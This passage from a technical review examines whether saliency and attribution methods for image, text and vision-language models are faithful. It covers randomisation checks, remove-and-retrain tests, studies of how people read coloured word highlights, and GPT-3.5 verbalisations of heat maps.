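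Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. It failed the test because its maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was randomized. Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which computes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of Inception had random weights. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the rank correlation for signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

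The multiplication by the input explains much of this. Take a row of four pixels with brightness 0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, where 0 is black:

| | Gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 2, 1, −3, 4 | 0, 0.9, −1.8, 0 |
| Random network | −1, −2, 5, 3 | 0, −1.8, 3.0, 0 |

The gradients are unrelated, yet both maps leave the black pixels blank and mark the two bright ones. The maps visibly differ only in their signs, which many heat maps don't show. So for a white digit on a black background, any gradients will produce a picture of the digit.

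Edges can also appear in a map because the network applies the same small filter across the whole picture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single layer of this kind. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. Across a patch of even sky, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient changes only where the picture changes. The map therefore traces outlines even if the filter is random. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no training or classifier, produces pictures strikingly similar to some of these maps.

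Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the digit clearly, and they warn that an analyst could accept such a map as genuine. If a method gave the same explanation whether a network was trained on CT scans with correct or shuffled diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

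*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the weight check depends on the pictures used. It built tasks in which each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the check on these tasks. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. This is a good reason not to reject guided backpropagation based on the original check. When a picture has one object on a plain background, a map can highlight little besides that object. But many real photographs are like that, and a user who sees a neat outline on one of them still can't tell whether the network has learned anything.

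Passing the weight-randomisation check doesn't prove that a method is accurate either. A method that used the weights to generate random noise would pass. The check can only detect methods that ignore the network, and newer methods don't necessarily ignore it. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps of an image transformer called HiT changed substantially when the researchers randomised its weights.

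Text is less prone to this illusion because a random selection of words doesn't form a picture. A milder version could still occur, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding would then favour content words whatever the gradient was, and readers expect to see those words highlighted.

### The same check on text classifiers

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) adapted the weight check to text. They used BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both on four datasets: film review sentences, longer film reviews, financial headlines and biographies. For each classifier, they trained a second copy from a different random start and made an "untrained" copy by randomising the layers on top of the transformer. They compared the top-ranked quarter of tokens in each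 pair of explanations, dividing the number of tokens the two sets shared by the total number of different tokens across both sets. Two random selections would score about 14%.

| Method | Overlap with the retrained copy | Overlap with the "untrained" copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
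| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

These are averages over all 16 combinations of model and dataset. A classifier's explanations should resemble those of an equally good classifier much more than those of a classifier with random output layers, but this was clearly true only for SHAP.

The result may be less damaging to the gradient methods than it looks, because the "untrained" copies were far from random. They kept their transformer layers, which contain nearly all of what the network has learned about language. SHAP otherwise did well, but for RoBERTa on long film reviews, its overlap was 85% with the "untrained" copy and only 50% with the retrained one. This could happen if the transformer layers had already reduced each review to something close to "positive" or "negative", because even random output layers would then respond to the same words.

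For the three gradient methods, Zafar and colleagues used the L2 norm, which discards signs. In the image experiments, the signs changed before the rest of the map. SHAP scores normally have signs, so some of SHAP's advantage may come from keeping them. Repeating the comparison with the absolute values of the SHAP scores would show how much.

They also deleted words in order of importance and counted how many deletions it took to change the prediction. Even for the "untrained" BERT on film review sentences, every method needed fewer deletions than a random order, and SHAP needed almost half as many as the random order. They count this as a failure, which seems wrong, because a network with random output layers still responds more to some words than to others, and a faithful method should find those words. The result does show that a good deletion score is not evidence that a classifier has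 learned anything sensible.

Zafar and colleagues later found that scoring sentences instead of words improved SHAP's results on the check against an untrained model, but did not improve those of integrated gradients. So larger units don't reliably solve the problem, even though they make text highlights look more like the regions of an image map.

Other kinds of explanation can look as good on random networks as on trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) studied the features that sparse autoencoders find inside language models. A standard automatic score for how well descriptions fit these features was similar for trained and randomised models. These are features inside the model, not word scores, but the same warning applies that an explanation can make sense to people when the network has learned nothing.

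### Removing the marked pixels and retraining

The weight check can't rank the methods that pass it. Hooker and colleagues proposed a more demanding test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures, five for each setting.
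4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures.

If a method finds the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than when someone removes the same number at random. Retraining deals with the unfamiliarity of the altered pictures, since the new networks have seen thousands like them. The researchers created 540 altered datasets from photographs of everyday objects, birds and food. These are the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels removed:

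| Ranking used to remove pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |

Lower is better, so the three standard methods did worse than random choice. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients from 15 noisy copies of a picture, did far better. Averaging without squaring did not produce a similar gain, and squaring a single estimate made the standard methods only slightly better than random. The slight gain suggests that pixels with large negative scores, which a ranking by signed score removes last, matter too.

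The random ranking is harder to beat than it sounds. Scattered gaps remove little information because a missing pixel usually resembles its neighbours. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared seemed to remove whole objects, while the standard methods removed pixels spread more widely over the picture. A map may therefore score better on ROAR because it is compact. In an experiment on small pictures, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) smoothed the maps of its own method, and their ROAR results improved to match those of two methods with naturally smooth maps, even though smoothing adds no information about the classifier.

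*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a perfect map marked exactly the pixels of each bird, removing them would leave a bird-shaped gap in every picture. A network could learn to recognise that gap, so an excellent map could get a poor score.

The test shows that an image map's clear appearance is weak evidence of its accuracy. Integrated gradients can leave a bird's outline visible and still rank the pixels no better than a random order does. The test doesn't prove, however, that standard image maps are worse than guesses about the network.

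### Removing the marked words and retraining

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* applies the same test to text, with mask tokens in place of the average colour. It also changes the procedure to account for repeated evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a method may correctly give "great" the highest score. But a model retrained with "great" masked can still classify the review as positive from "liked", so its accuracy doesn't fall and the method gets no credit.

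Recursive ROAR therefore recomputes the scores each time it masks the top 10% of tokens and retrains the model, then uses the new scores to choose the next 10%. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should point to "liked". The researchers checked this on artificial data with 16 inputs, four of which carried the same information. Recursive ROAR produced exactly the same curve as a perfect ranking, but ordinary ROAR did not.

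They summarise the whole curve in one number:

score = area between the random curve and the method's curve / area between the random curve and the floor

The floor is the performance with every token masked. Suppose accuracy is 90% on full texts and 50% with everything masked. With half the tokens masked, accuracy is 80% for random masking and 60% for masking based on the method. If we join these points with straight lines, the area between the random and method curves is 10 and the area between the random curve and the floor is 25, so the score is 10/25, or 40%. A score of zero means the method is no better than random, and 100% means that performance drops to the floor immediately.

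The table gives scores for RoBERTa and for an LSTM with an attention layer. In the bAbI task, models answer questions about short artificial stories.

| Dataset | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: integrated gradients | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 25.4 | 35.1 | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| Review sentences (SST) | 26.1 | 32.9 | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 |
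| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 50.7 | 56.7 | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 |
| Diabetes records | 57.9 | 26.1 | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 34.0 | −27.9 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 |

On RoBERTa, the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients scored above zero by more than the reported margin of error in 22 of 24 tests, which covered eight datasets. The best method depended on the model and the task. Integrated gradients was best for RoBERTa on sentence pairs but worse than random for the LSTM on the same pairs, and it takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Performance usually fell most when the first 10% or 20% of tokens were removed, so the methods seem to be better at finding the most important words than at ranking the rest.

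Standard methods usually beat random choice on text and didn't on images, but the two experiments differ too much to show that text highlights are more faithful, which would be the reverse of the remark about clarity. Recursion helps, and on the diabetes records the gradient beat random masking only with the recursive version. Hooker and colleagues did not use recursion on their images because it took too much computation. Random masking is also easier to beat on text, where a missing word's neighbours rarely repeat it. In addition, RoBERTa was originally trained to fill in masked words, so its training had already included the mask token. A fair comparison would run the recursive version on images and compare compact maps with compact random patches. Without that comparison, these results are no evidence that image maps are more faithful than text highlights.

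Masking words can reveal the label, much as a bird-shaped gap does in an image. If a method marks "bad" as evidence for a negative review, the test masks the word in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones. A retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. This makes the method look less faithful than it is, and may explain why RoBERTa's performance on the third bAbI task rose slightly with 60% of the tokens masked.

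Both versions of the test replace the classifier with retrained copies, so they can assess a method for a given type of model and task, but not an individual map.

### How people read coloured words

Even perfectly faithful scores don't help readers who misunderstand them. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short English reviews with the words coloured in shades of red. The workers rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers wanted to test how people read the colours, so they coloured the words at random, with no connection to a word's length or meaning. If people read only the colours, nothing else about the word should affect their ratings.

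Colour had by far the strongest effect, but several other things mattered as well:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured box.
- **Sentiment.** Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour.
- **Sentence length.** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- **Order.** Ratings crept up over the course of the 150 reviews.
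- **Rank.** A word got a lower rating if other words in the sentence had stronger colours.

The effect of sentiment suggests that people were partly rating which words would have mattered to them, rather than to the model. One worker gave a red full stop a 3, unsure why it should be important. Another gave a red "it" in "took care of it" the top rating of 7 but found it puzzling, since "it" means nothing outside the phrase. Both had noticed that the highlights don't show how a word mattered, but they responded in opposite ways.

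Not every item on the list is a mistake. Readers can reasonably judge a shade relative to its neighbours when nobody has explained what the darkest red means, but letting a word's length affect their judgement is harder to defend.

A second experiment used German sentences, a fact-checking task and 25 participants. It again found effects of word length, sentence length and order, along with new effects of capital letters, grammatical role and position in the sentence. A third experiment replaced the random scores with integrated gradients from a sentiment model, and word length still distorted the ratings. Bar charts above the words removed this distortion, probably because every word's bar has the same width. Schuff and colleagues also tried correcting the colours for the expected errors, which removed the drift over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Most of the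 other effects remained with both methods.

These experiments didn't include pictures, so they don't show that people read text highlights worse than image maps. Large coloured areas might attract undue attention in photographs too. Image maps from Adebayo and colleagues' random networks still showed outlines, which suggests that viewers of image maps also supply their own reasons.

### Putting the scores into sentences

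In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) turned heat maps into short written explanations, which might work better if colours mislead people. They cite a user study by Colin, Fel and others to support the point that heat maps take expert knowledge to interpret. They also cite work by Jacovi, Schuff and others in which neighbouring words also affected how people read a highlight.

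They explained BERT's predictions with integrated gradients and presented the scores in several forms, including an ordinary heat map, fixed sentence templates filled with the highest-scoring words and phrases, and explanations written by GPT-3.5, which received the text with a score after each word. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics saw each text with one form of explanation and guessed BERT's prediction. Hase and Bansal had used a similar test. The participants then rated how easy the explanation was to understand, from 1 to 7.

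| | Heat map | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: correct guesses | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Film reviews, BERT wrong: correct guesses | 74.5% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| Film reviews: ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News topics: correct guesses | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News topics, BERT wrong: correct guesses | 70.2% | 69.4% | 64.5% |
| News topics: ease of understanding | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

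GPT-3.5's explanations were the easiest to understand on both datasets, but on the news dataset they led to the fewest correct guesses. So people can find an explanation clearer without learning more about the classifier from it.

GPT-3.5's explanations may have succeeded on film reviews because they hinted at BERT's prediction, which GPT-3.5 had access to, rather than because they described the scores well. Feldhus and colleagues deleted the predicted label and close synonyms from the explanations, but a phrase such as "associated with positive emotions" still reveals the prediction. GPT-3.5 also sometimes wrote that a prediction looked doubtful, which would help readers in the cases where BERT was wrong.

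GPT-3.5 also made plain errors. It changed "good premise" to "bad premise" in one explanation and presented two of the lowest-scoring words as important in another. It interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of the film reviews, where it tended to confuse a negative score with negative sentiment. The templates can't make such errors, because they only insert words that had high scores. However, readers found them less helpful than heat maps.

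The high figures for every format are also hard to interpret because participants could read the text. Someone who recognises a glowing review will guess "positive", which will usually match an accurate classifier's prediction. Feldhus and colleagues had no group that saw the text without an explanation, so the table can't show whether any format helped.

The remark by Muscato and colleagues needs the same control. One could plant a known clue in an image classifier and in a text classifier, then ask people to predict how each classifier's output will change when the clue is moved or removed. Some people would see real maps, some maps from networks with random weights, and some no maps. If image maps are clearer in a useful sense, real ones should improve people's predictions more than text highlights do, and maps from the random networks should not improve them.

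### Pictures and words in one model

Some newer models take a picture and a question together, so a single attribution method has to score both. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models of this kind that write out some reasoning before they answer. These models treat each patch of the picture as a token, alongside the words of the question.

Existing methods assigned most of the attribution to words. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, the ten highest-scoring tokens under each of two earlier methods included no image patches. Many were answer letters, punctuation and words from the question. A heat map of the picture alone would have hidden this, because software normally scales the colours so that the strongest patch looks bright even if its score is low.

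Yuan and colleagues blame part of the problem on the written reasoning. A patch can influence a word in the reasoning, which then influences the answer. If a police officer's cap contributes 0.2 to the word "badge", and "badge" contributes 0.5 to the answer, this path adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the cap's score, before any reduction for path length. Their method, VTRACE, adds up all such paths. In their example, an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 patches when they counted only direct contributions, 51st when they followed the strongest path, and second when they included every path.

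They then put patches and words on a common scale by masking the picture, the prompt text and both, and measuring how far the log-probability of the model's response falls each time. With D for the fall, the picture's share of the credit is its Shapley value:

φ(picture) = ½ · [D(picture) + D(both) − D(text)]

If the falls are 3 for the picture, 5 for the text and 6 for both, the picture gets ½ · (3 + 6 − 5) = 2 and the text gets 4. VTRACE then multiplies all the patch scores by the same number so that their total is half that of the words. This does not change how the patches rank against each other.

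On six sets of visual reasoning problems, the model's response got worse faster when researchers removed the tokens ranked highest by VTRACE than when they removed those ranked highest by seven other methods. VTRACE's average deletion score was 18% better. The test gives VTRACE some advantage because it removes tokens, and VTRACE sets the balance between picture and text by masking them. Masked inputs also differ from ordinary ones, so VTRACE's estimates of how much the picture and text each contribute may partly reflect how the model reacts to a missing picture.

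In this setting, the evidence from the picture was harder to trace than the evidence from the words. A bright patch on the officer's cap in a heat map would look clear to a viewer, but it would not show that the cap affected the answer through words such as "badge", or how much the model relied on the picture.
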